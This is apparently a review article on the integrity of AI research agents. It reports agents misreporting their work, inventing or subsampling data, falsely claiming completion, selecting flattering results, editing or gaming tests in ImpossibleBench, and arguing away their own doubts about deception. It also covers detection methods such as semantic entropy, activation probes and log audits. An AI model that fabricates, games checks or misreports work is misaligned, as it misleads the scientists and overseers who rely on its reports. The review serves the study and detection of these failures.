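| Reporting only the flattering metric | Not found, but the order of metrics in the prompt affected its choice | Not found, but it reported neither requested metric in 16 of 40 runs |
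| Selecting results by test score | Found: choice of the best-trained experiment fell from 78.5% to 43.5% | Found: it fell from 82.0% to 31.5% |

Whether Agent Laboratory reports metrics selectively is a little less clear than the table suggests. When one of the metrics was listed first, the system reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering one. When the order was reversed, it usually reported both, but in three of ten runs it reported only the more flattering one. Three runs are too few to show selective reporting.

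The leakage test also unexpectedly revealed that Agent Laboratory had used a subset of the data in one run and invented data in another, and neither paper mentioned it. The AI Scientist v2 subsampled or invented data in five of its 20 runs, and some of its papers left this out too. Four of those five runs had reported test accuracies between 97% and 100%, which no honest method could reach on the data supplied. The full dataset was available in every case. In its logs, Agent Laboratory gave faster training or prototyping as the reason, so agents sometimes substitute data just to save time.

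Selecting by test score is largely a fault of the scaffold, because the scaffold showed those scores to the selection step. Hiding them would remove this fault without changing the model. *SciIntegrity-Bench* reused the other three traps with newer models and found one case of misconduct in 63 runs, in the choice of benchmark. But it used a much simpler scaffold, so better models may not fully explain the low rate.

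### Claims of completion on 97 research tasks

An agent can also report incomplete work as finished. *FrontierChallenge* (Apodex Team, 2026) tested twelve models on 97 tasks in fields such as quantum chemistry, molecular dynamics and materials characterisation. Each task supplied the data and listed what to deliver, usually a mix of code, tables, figures and a report. In one task, the agent had to measure how fast cells closed a wound in 18 microscope images, test the difference between two groups and write up the method.

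A run passed only if it met every requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol (in the Codex scaffold) and Grok 4.6 (in Claude Code) did best, each completing 20 tasks, or 20.6%. GLM-5.2 completed three. Average scores for partial progress were much higher, from 67.5 to 87.9 out of 100. In materials characterisation these scores reached 88.1, yet no model passed more than 9% of the tasks. The model made by Apodex finished in the lower half, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

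Of the 970 runs in Claude Code, 849 failed, and in 641 of these (75.5%) the agent's final message contained words claiming completion. Such words also appeared in 90.1% of the successful runs. Runs with a claim of completion therefore passed only slightly more often (about 109 of 750, or 14.5%) than runs overall (12.5%).

The analysis searched for wording, so its count can include agents that did not lie. A message can announce a completed report and still list what is missing from it, and an agent that met 95% of the requirements may not have known that it had missed one. Encountering tool errors did not predict failure either. Agents met at least one in 94.2% of the successful runs and 80.7% of the failed ones. Errors are a normal part of the work, and a good agent recovers from them.

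### False belief or pressure to finish?

An agent that runs 19 simulations and reports 20 has hallucinated in the narrow sense, but the error can have two different causes. The agent may be working from wrong or muddled information about what it ran, or it may have the right information and misreport it because its instructions or training push it to deliver a finished result. Better records would help in the first case but do little in the second.

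The software around an agent can mislead it about whether an experiment worked. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes more than a dozen misleading success signals from a trial with two agents. One simulation exited normally after a fatal input error, and a set-up program would have supplied the wrong database while reporting that the database was verified. An agent that trusts such a signal will report an experiment that never ran properly, even if it is free to admit failure. The researchers then required agents to judge success from the files a run produces.

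Agents can also mix up their own results. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked numbers in papers by research agents against the agents' files. Of 53 numbers without proper support, 47 were in the files but described a different quantity. One agent reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another took a "multiplier" of 1.57 from a record of a step that lasted 1.57 seconds. The other six were not in the files, though some came from earlier literature or from calculations that the agent may not have saved.

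These errors look more like confusion than fabrication, but some of them favored the agent's own method. In one paper, the accuracy reported for the agent's new method was actually that of the baseline it was meant to beat. Accidental mix-ups should hurt the agent's method about as often as they help it, so it would be useful to count how many errors go each way.

The prompt experiment in *SciIntegrity-Bench* is the best evidence that pressure to keep going contributes to concealment. Removing the instructions to keep going gave the agents no new information about the data, yet the number of concealed cases fell from 13 to 2. In most of those cases, the model probably already had the information it needed to report truthfully. Ignorance of the rules is also an unlikely explanation, because a model can evidently recognise fabrication when someone openly requests it and still fabricate when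 a task leaves a gap to fill. In an example from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to change an accuracy of 0.710 to 0.85 in a results file, and the model refused and called the change data fabrication.

Traces sometimes show the model noticing a problem and continuing anyway. In one *SciIntegrity-Bench* task, a company set each month's advertising budget as a share of the previous month's sales, so a correlation between the two didn't show that advertising worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested a way around this in a code comment, dropped the idea, and reported a return of about 1,099% on advertising. In *Trilemma* (2026), a staffing task unrelated to research, agents noticed in their written reasoning that they were being deceptive, then argued the objection away. An added instruction seemed to make them skip the doubt without making them more honest, although the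 effect was small. A trace with no sign of doubt is therefore weak evidence of an honest mistake.

An agent that makes up data under pressure early in a run can also come to treat it as real later. If it fills an empty file with generated readings, its next script may print "data loaded, 2,400 rows". Twenty steps later, that line may be all that remains in the prompt, so the model writing the report sees no sign that the readings were generated. *PRBench* suggests a similar problem, in which agents follow their original instructions less closely during long runs. The full trace would still contain the script that generated the readings, which shows where the data came from but not what the model took into account when it wrote the report.

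### Does permission to stop help?

If agents substitute partly because stopping does not seem to be an option, offering that option should help. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tried this with programming tasks. It altered the tests that check a program so that they contradicted the written specification. An agent could then pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them.

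On the harder tasks, the prompt told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, but GPT-5 still cheated in 54% of cases and o3 in 49%. When agents could also submit a short code to ask for human help and end the run, cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, with only a small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. It fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1. On easier tasks, a stricter prompt alone cut cheating from 92% to 1% for GPT-5 and from over 85% to 33% for o3.

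Fixing a program is not the same as running an experiment, and these models are more than a year old. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested some newer ones on questions that the available documents could not answer. In one version the prompt allowed the agent to abstain, and in another the search tool itself reported that it had no answer. The two approaches worked for different models:

| Share of unanswerable questions on which the agent abstained | Ordinary search | Permission in the prompt | Refusal by the tool |
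|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Haiku 4.5 | 24.4% | 32.3% | 83.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 17.3% | 3.2% |

The two newer Claude models mostly answered despite the failed tool calls. Developers can't assume that a more capable model will stop when a tool call fails, or that a safeguard tested on one model will work on its successor.

There is less evidence on rewards. The same study included Search-R1, a model whose training rewarded exact answers and never rewarded "unknown". When the tool refused, Search-R1 abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers to 94% of the questions. Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring would predict this result, but one model isn't enough to establish the cause. A proper test would be to train two copies of one model, rewarding only one for reporting that a task can't be done, and then give both an empty data file.

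Instructions that permit an agent to report failure must also make clear what an acceptable failure looks like. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a set of data-analysis tasks, one version of the instructions states that the project correctly ends if the numbers rule out the next step. The agent should then report which condition failed, the value that failed it and what must happen before the analysis can resume. Under such a rule, the catalyst agent's entry for molybdenum nitride at 700 kelvin would read "did not converge, no yield", and a chemist would know which combination to try again.

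## How often do the errors reach finished papers?

Tests with missing data or planted traps are designed to provoke errors, so they can't show how often an ordinary project ends in a faulty paper. Two large studies from autumn 2026 followed agents through to finished papers, and their results seem to disagree. In one, 114 of 135 papers failed an integrity check. In the other, agents wrote 936 studies, and auditing agents that recomputed headline findings from the saved files reproduced every claim they tested.

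### Fifteen open questions

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 questions, all answerable by computation, came from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. About half were exploratory, such as how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, internet access and a powerful computer. It had no time limit, and the scaffold relaunched it up to five times if its work was unfinished.

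The scientists also set the conditions that a good follow-up had to meet. Some concerned integrity, such as whether every number came from a log file and whether the code did what the paper described. Others concerned the scientific targets and the completeness of the submitted files. Claude Opus 5 drafted the detailed task descriptions and checklists, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. The agents could read all the conditions in advance. GPT-6 Astra then graded every paper four times, and a paper passed a check if at least three of the four gradings agreed that it had.

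| Agent | Papers passing every integrity check (of 15) | Papers passing at least 90% of them | Integrity checks passed | Other checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 67% |
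| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54% | 44% |

Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, supplied everything the task required, and none met all of the scientists' targets.

The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 papers, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and false claims of completed work in 68. Many of these errors slightly misstated what the agent had done. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who re-analysed the judgments, describe one paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that claimed ten repeats when the agent had run nine. Results typed into the code by hand appeared in only two papers. Integrity failures therefore range from careless description, such as an overstated number of repeats that may not change the conclusion, to results that don't exist.

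The pass mark was also strict, because a paper had to meet all of its roughly 18 integrity checks. An agent that met each check with a probability of 0.95 would meet all 18 only 40% of the time (0.95¹⁸). But allowing a paper to fail up to a tenth of its checks only reduces the number of failing papers from 114 to 104, and six of the nine agents still have no passing papers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' hand-labelled numbers give a better idea of how much of a paper is affected. They deliberately oversampled numbers that were easy to trace. After correction for this, roughly a quarter to a third of the numerical results in the sampled papers lacked proper support. Most of the unsupported numbers were real values reported for the wrong quantity (see the previous section).

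### How far to trust the judge

GPT-6 Astra, the language model that graded the papers, came from the same company as the two agents with the most passes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same checklist. Claude passed 12, including 7 of the 24 that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed 1 of the 6 that GPT-6 Astra had passed. At those rates, Claude would fail about 62% of all 135 papers, compared with the 84% that GPT-6 Astra failed.

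That estimate is rough because Claude Opus 5.5 graded most of the papers only once, and its verdicts vary. When Lee and colleagues had it grade 52 papers four times each, it gave the same integrity verdict every time for only 69% of them, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents as the most honest group, so favouritism probably doesn't explain their lead.

Lee and colleagues also compared their grading with the opinions of the scientists, who each read three of the agents' papers on their own question. The grading matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a paper had achieved its goal. This is good evidence that the papers fell short scientifically, but little evidence about their integrity, since the scientists were not given the code or logs. The comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, so it could reveal faults that the judge had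 missed but not any that it had reported wrongly.

### An agent that checks its own list

To see how the failures arose, Lee and colleagues read 64 of the traces. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one, so four planned runs never took place. The agent then built a completion checker from the launch program's list instead of the original plan. The checker reported that all 41 runs on the list had finished, and the agent relied on it in later reviews without noticing the missing four.

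In 34 traces the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but continued without fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, acknowledged that its method had missed the efficiency target and performed worse than the baseline on all three additional materials, then wrote a paper based on those results. A paper like this can be honest and still not meet the scientist's conditions. In 21 traces the agent reduced the scope of the work without permission, which counts as silent substitution only if the paper hides the change.

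Longer runs did not produce better papers. DeepSeek V4 Pro took a median of 19.5 hours per run, and GPT-6 Astra took 1.3. Weak agents tended to run longer. After adjusting for the agent and the task, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no clear link between hours and integrity, so their results did not show that errors pile up with time.

### 936 agents and a ledger

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the second study, which ran for twelve weeks. A group led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall connected 936 agents, run by 35 human laboratories, through a shared preprint server and a chat workspace. About two thirds of the agents used Claude models. People chose the topics, budgets and hardware, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments trained or examined fairly small open-weight language models, so other agents could check the results by running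 the code.

The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files behind them. In the catalyst search, such a link would let a reader trace the 44% yield for molybdenum nitride to a script that extended a straight line, rather than to a simulation. The paper's interpretation of a correctly linked file can still be wrong.

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in total, with many corrections coming within hours of the original claim. Agents can therefore correct mistakes without a human telling them to, but we can't calculate what share they correct, because nobody knows how many errors the other 42 agents made or missed. The community also came to give negative results the same credit as positive ones, which removed one reason to hide them. Only 22.6% of all the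 studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

Review worked much better when the reviewer ran or read the code. One laboratory founded a journal whose referees at first saw only the text. They noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which had disclosed the limitation. The agent editor said the referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one", so an objection from them was almost no evidence that a draft was broken.

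When the referee panel stopped because its credit had run out, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious gap in each. In one, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent saw the editor's warning, audited its own submission and found that the test answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

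A guest editor later wrote scripts to test 276 of the referees' criticisms against the studies' saved data. The main conclusion failed in 77 of the 156 tests of major criticisms (49%) and in 24 of the 120 tests of minor ones (20%). Several criticisms may concern the same paper, so these percentages are not shares of papers. They still show that a paper's conclusion can fail even when its headline number matches the saved data.

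The agents were weakest at interpreting results. Sixty-eight percent of the 552 abstracts that reported null results treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. The agents' journal flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. Some agents mistook equipment faults for discoveries, and one plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

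Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans'. However, Maier notes that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human preprints. The ratings also came from two language models that read only the text, and text-only reviewers had done badly elsewhere in the same study.

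### Why the two pictures differ

The society of agents had an easier task than the agents in *Into the Unknown*, because it is easier to report a modest finding accurately than to reach a target that somebody else has set. In *Into the Unknown*, a scientist fixed the question, the target and much of the method, and an agent that tested something easier had failed. In the society, people set only the topic, so an agent could choose a question it was able to answer. On continual learning, the largest research thread, most agents diagnosed a problem in a test system they had built themselves. Only 11% of the agents' studies in this thread proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76% of human conference papers on the same subject.

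The society of agents also kept better records than the agents in Lee and colleagues' study. Lee and colleagues required every number to trace to a log, but 128 of their 135 papers came with inadequate files or records. An instruction to keep records evidently isn't enough for most agents. A shared ledger and other agents that rerun the code may help, although no experiment has compared the same agents with and without them.

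Scoring probably accounts for much of the rest. Suppose each of the 2,050 numbers in a typical ledger study has an independent 99.9% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.999²⁰⁵⁰, or about 13%. A rule that fails a paper for any wrong number would therefore reject about 87% of papers, even though only 0.1% of the numbers are wrong. This means error rates per number and per paper can't be compared directly, though it doesn't explain the result of *Into the Unknown*, which checked only a few numbers per paper. The widespread overclaiming also suggests that many of the 936 studies would have failed a strict check of their conclusions.

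### Three smaller tests

In its *InnovationEval* test, the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique for language models as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

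The agents claimed more than they had achieved. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary, the agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their traces show that they were aware of it. Picking the best run can make random variation look like improvement. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's mean score. Two equally good methods would therefore seem to differ by about 1.5 points if the agent reported the best of ten runs for one and a single run for the other. After Epoch AI removed the selection that the task didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement was left.

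In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One task was to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other to detect failures in a type of neural network. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each task. It completed all the engineering without human help, but both authors rejected its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

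Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news article, says that the agent settled on a hypothesis too early, failed to turn back when a method didn't work, and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little. It also left much of its time and computing budget unused, so a lack of resources can't explain why it didn't try something else. The article says the agent caught its own hallucinations and didn't try to game the task, so false statements were not the main problem in this case.

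R&D World points out that the graders had spent months on the same questions and knew a machine had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. The agent also had to submit a paper even if it had found nothing worth publishing. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold showed nearly all the same failures.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four earlier attempts to produce research papers with AI agents. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the stages from idea to outline, and Claude Code wrote the programs and the papers. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper accepted by Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Recurring problems included a bias towards defaults from the training data, gradual departures from the planned method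 under pressure, and claims of success despite obvious failures.

### What the model's weaknesses explain

Many of the 85 papers with contradicted numbers and the 68 with false claims of completed work contain hallucinations in the narrow sense, whether the agent confused its results or misreported them to make the work look finished. These counts don't include every hallucination, because the integrity checks mostly compared a paper with its own code and logs. A false activation energy could pass if the agent used it in the program and reported it faithfully. A ledger would also link the resulting yield to a genuine output file.

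Brittle planning is the most likely cause of the failures to backtrack, both in the 34 traces that Lee and colleagues identified and in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. Similarly, when the organisers of the society of agents let agents see one another's scores, the agents crowded around an early leader instead of exploring, much as the catalyst agent stays with platinum after one good run.

Only Trehan and Chopra list training-data bias as a cause, and neither large study reports a measure of it. An integrity check would not catch a search that ignored a promising but obscure material, because the paper and logs would still agree. Detecting the bias would require comparing the agent's choices with and without familiar names, which none of these studies did.

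Other failures have little to do with the three weaknesses. An ordinary programming mistake in Claude Fable 5's completion checker led to a false claim. Missing log files are mainly a failure to follow instructions. Reporting the best of many runs requires no false belief, and human researchers do it too.

The differences between agents suggest that the model matters a lot. The four Claude models in *Into the Unknown* ran in the same scaffold, but Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90% of the integrity checks and Claude Opus 5 passed only 60%. The comparison between companies is less clear because each company's models ran in a different scaffold.

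### Which agents, tasks and papers get counted

The 84% failure rate is an average over nine agents, six of which failed every time, so it depends heavily on which agents were included. For the three best agents, the rate is 53% (24 of 45 papers). For GPT-6 Astra alone, it is 27% (4 of 15), with a 95% interval from about 8% to 55%.

The choice of task matters just as much. Epoch AI compared its agents with a single human invention, chosen because it had worked. Most human attempts to invent a training method probably fail as well, so reaching 15% of a successful method's gain doesn't show how an agent compares with a typical researcher. Kirgis and colleagues used only two questions, both about AI. An agent allowed to choose its own question, by contrast, can avoid the ones it would get wrong.

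Showing only selected papers can hide failures completely. A reader who saw only Trehan and Chopra's accepted paper would not know about the other three attempts. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, notes that people chose which outputs to show in earlier demonstrations, and instead reports every run of a new system. All five runs produced a paper whose results could be recomputed, and AI reviewers judged the papers at or near workshop standard. But the five runs came after 13 development runs, and the reviewers read only the papers.

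*Into the Unknown* also lacks a human comparison, because no scientist has carried out its 15 projects and submitted the code, logs and paper to the same judge. Human papers would presumably fail some of the 18 integrity checks too, and without a human failure rate nobody can tell how much of the 84% is specific to agents.

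## How can the errors be detected?

A person or program can detect an error only by comparing the agent's work with something else: other answers from the same model, published sources, the original plan, the logs, or the choices the agent makes when its results are different. In the catalyst search, published sources might reveal a wrong activation energy, but only the logs can show that a simulation crashed.

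### Asking the same question again

The simplest check is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Wording gets in the way, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning first:

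1. Sample several answers from the model (ten in most of their tests).
2. Use a language model to decide which answers imply each other, and put those in the same group.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of each group.

In the simplest version, *p* is just the share of answers in the group. Suppose the catalyst agent's model gives the activation energy of molybdenum nitride as 90 kilojoules per mole six times, 80 three times and 120 once. The semantic entropy is

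−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with all different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30. A value of 0.90 is a good reason to look up the correct number. The entropy doesn't show which answer is right, and here the most common one is wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open-weight models and five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and school mathematics. They measured its accuracy by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

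Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. Measured quantities are also hard to group, since 90 and 90.4 kilojoules per mole are equivalent for some purposes but not for others.

Long reports need an extra step, because two versions of a report may differ only in which facts they cover. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies into single claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) checks claims more directly, by testing whether each of 25 new responses supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. This sampling takes a lot of compute, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a Bayesian estimate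 that needs less. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that small changes to a model can shift the probabilities used to calculate the score, so the score may also be less stable than it looks.

### Errors that a model repeats

If the model learned the value 90 from a faulty table, it may give 90 every time. The entropy of its answers is then 0, and the error goes undetected. This can also happen with a less consistent model, because one that answers 90 with a probability of 0.95 will give ten identical answers 60% of the time.

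Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover such errors. They designed it for "confabulations", their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the same word in nearly the opposite sense, for errors that persist however the user phrases the question.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples but about as many self-consistent ones. Asking the same question again and comparing the answers therefore catches a smaller share of the errors in larger models.

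They also tested probes. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small neural network that reads these numbers at the end of an answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. Its developers train it on answers they already know to be right or wrong. The table gives the average AUROC over four models and two question sets:

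| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe of the model's own activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probes of the model and a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy performs poorly on self-consistent errors almost by definition. These errors have an entropy close to zero, while some correct answers vary a little, so those correct answers can look more suspicious than the errors.

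Probes are better at finding repeated errors, but they need labelled examples from a similar subject. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on one question set and tested it on the other, its AUROC for repeated errors fell to 0.75 with the first model and 0.83 with the second. A laboratory working on an obscure catalyst would have to use a probe trained on another subject, since it has no collection of known errors about that catalyst.

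Much of the benefit of a second model may come from its greater knowledge. On science questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe of that model alone scored 0.825. A probe of the much larger Llama 3.1-70B, reading the same answers, scored 0.874, and combining the two added only 0.005. A second model is also useful when the first is a closed commercial one, because users can't read its activations but can give its answers to an open model. However, Tan and colleagues tested short answers to factual questions, and a long agent trace would be a harder test.

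### Checking claims against published sources

Feng and colleagues built an audit that looks for outside evidence instead. It is separate from their experiment with repaired runs, and it is cheap enough to use on every run:

1. A language model splits the agent's messages into single factual claims and groups them by concept. The program first removes the text that tools returned, so that it doesn't mistake a retrieved abstract for the agent's own claim.
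2. The program looks for evidence on each concept in four places: the passages behind the question, neighbouring entries in a graph of biomedical concepts, the web and the research literature. It stops at the first place that returns anything.
3. A judge model, usually GPT-4o, decides whether the evidence supports the claims, refutes them or leaves them unverifiable. The program converts these verdicts into penalties of 0, 1 and 0.5.

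The audit then gives more weight to errors about well-connected concepts, on the theory that more of the later reasoning depends on them. The degree of a concept is its number of links in the graph, and a claim with penalty ρ gets the weight

*w* = 1 + log(1 + degree)

Concepts missing from the graph have a weight of 1. The severity of a run is Σ*w*ρ / Σ*w*.

This weighting could fail badly in the catalyst search. Suppose platinum has 20 links, giving it a weight of 4.04, and molybdenum nitride is missing from the graph, giving it a weight of 1. An agent makes one claim about each, plus a true claim about another missing concept. If only the platinum claim is false, the severity is 4.04/6.04 = 0.67. If only the molybdenum nitride claim is false, the severity is 1/6.04 = 0.17, even though that error makes the agent miss the best catalyst. Links in the literature reflect how much researchers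 have written about a concept, but an experiment can depend on a concept they have hardly studied.

The penalty for unverifiable claims is also poorly suited to research, because an agent whose claims were all new and true would score 0.5, which is worse than the average score of each of the ten models that Feng and colleagues tested. And checking claims against the published literature can't detect when an agent misreports its own data, for example by giving a 61% yield as 71% in its summary.

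Feng and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers through false steps. They base this on the finding that accuracy and severity are only weakly related across models. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini both answered 59% of the protein questions correctly, but their severity scores were 0.36 and 0.27.

By default, the audit computes severity only for runs that ended in a wrong answer. If the published scores used that setting, they measure how bad a model's reasoning is only when it fails. Across the ten models, the published scores give correlations between accuracy and severity of 0.24 on the protein questions and 0.47 on the pathology questions, but with so few models, neither is clearly different from zero. A positive correlation could also arise because accurate models fail mainly on the hardest questions. Models probably do sometimes reach right answers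 through false steps, especially in multiple-choice tests, but measuring how often would require auditing the successful runs too.

Feng and colleagues have not checked the verdicts against experts on a large scale, so it is also unclear how reliable they are. The audit's main advantage is its low cost. Running and auditing ten models on 1,295 questions cost about $350, or less than three cents per run.

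### Comparing the experiment with its plan

Auditing the claims in a report would miss many silent substitutions, because every sentence may be plausible. Yu and colleagues examined 30 reproductions of machine-learning papers with ABE-Ralph, a system that compares the work with a plan written in advance. This plan, called a contract, lists the datasets, the methods to compare, the parts the code must contain, the expected scores and the time limits.

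The system looks for agents that replace the core of a method, change the set-up without saying so, or stop early while claiming a full test. It also looks for experiments so small that the conclusion reverses, and for correct numbers stored under the wrong names. Seventeen of the 30 runs had at least one of these faults. In one, the agent had to test a learning algorithm on simulated walking and running robots. All nine of these tests crashed, and the agent claimed success based on a much simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart.

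On paper, a reproduction must pass three checks. The numerical check requires that the method beats its baseline if it did so in the original paper, and that its score is close to the published one:

|score − published score| / |published score| ≤ ε

If the published score is 0.78 and the tolerance ε is 5%, a score between 0.741 and 0.819 would pass the first check. The second check compares the experiment's logic with the paper's claims, and the third compares the structure of the code with that of the original method.

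The program described in the appendix is simpler. Its numerical check looks only for the names of the expected datasets and method in the results file. Its structural check searches the code for the names of required components, so an agent could pass by giving an empty component the right name. In the second check, Claude reads the paper's main claims and the agent's report without seeing the code or logs. The agent also ran on Claude, so it and the reviewer could share mistaken beliefs.

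Yu and colleagues report that ABE-Ralph's reproductions scored 58.8 out of 100, compared with 51.0 for Claude Code. When they removed one check at a time, removing the reviewer lowered the score most, by 5.5 points. These scores measure the quality of the finished work, so they don't show how many faults the checks caught. Removing a check also changed the agent's instructions, which could have affected the score by itself. Without a comparison with human labels, we don't know how many substitutions ABE-Ralph missed or how many of its alarms were false. One agent's results failed the numerical check partly because it had written "acc" instead of "accuracy".

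A contract is also harder to write for new research, which has no published score to match, but it can still specify the procedure. A contract for the catalyst search could require 20 completed simulations of 60 seconds each, and a program could count them in the logs. That would reveal the missing molybdenum nitride run even if nobody knew the true yield. However, ABE-Ralph's mode for open-ended discovery skips the structural check.

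### The paper alone, or with logs and code

Luo and colleagues measured how much seeing the logs and code helps an auditor. They had planted traps for four faults, and for each fault they collected 200 projects by the two AI scientist systems, half of them with the fault. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the projects for the fault, first with only the paper and then with the logs and code as well.

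| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leakage from test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Reporting only the flattering metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than chance. With all the material, it found 78.3% of the faults instead of 47.0%, and it wrongly flagged 30.0% of the sound projects instead of 44.3%. The F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. The gain for leakage makes sense, because a paper rarely shows which data the code used for training.

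A false-alarm rate of 30% is still a serious problem when faults are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects have a particular fault. The auditor would correctly flag about 78 and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900, so only 22% of its flags would be correct. It could help a human decide what to read first, but a journal should not reject papers based on its flags alone.

The test was also easier than a real audit in some ways. The auditor had a description of the one fault to look for, and Luo and colleagues had inserted some of the faults by editing the code and logs. They gave the auditor the logs and code together, so the comparison doesn't show which helped more. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and a stronger model might do better.

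### Testing whether results affect choices

Logs show that an agent received a result, but not that the result influenced its next choice. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *REPLAYLENS*, test this by changing the record of past experiments and asking the agent to choose again. They can

- swap the scores between options
- move complete records to other places in the list
- rename the options everywhere
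- move the names while leaving the scores in place

An agent that follows the evidence should react when the scores are swapped, but not when complete records are moved or all the names are changed. The last two changes serve as controls, which shuffling or hiding results alone does not provide. Because a model can give different answers to the same question, Xu and colleagues ask each version twice and subtract the disagreement within versions from the disagreement between versions.

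In the main test, GPT-6 Astra used a record of 24 past trials to choose among four ways of collecting data for a classifier. Swapping the scores changed 81% of its choices after correction, while moving complete records changed none. Its choices always matched the simple rule of picking the option with the highest average score.

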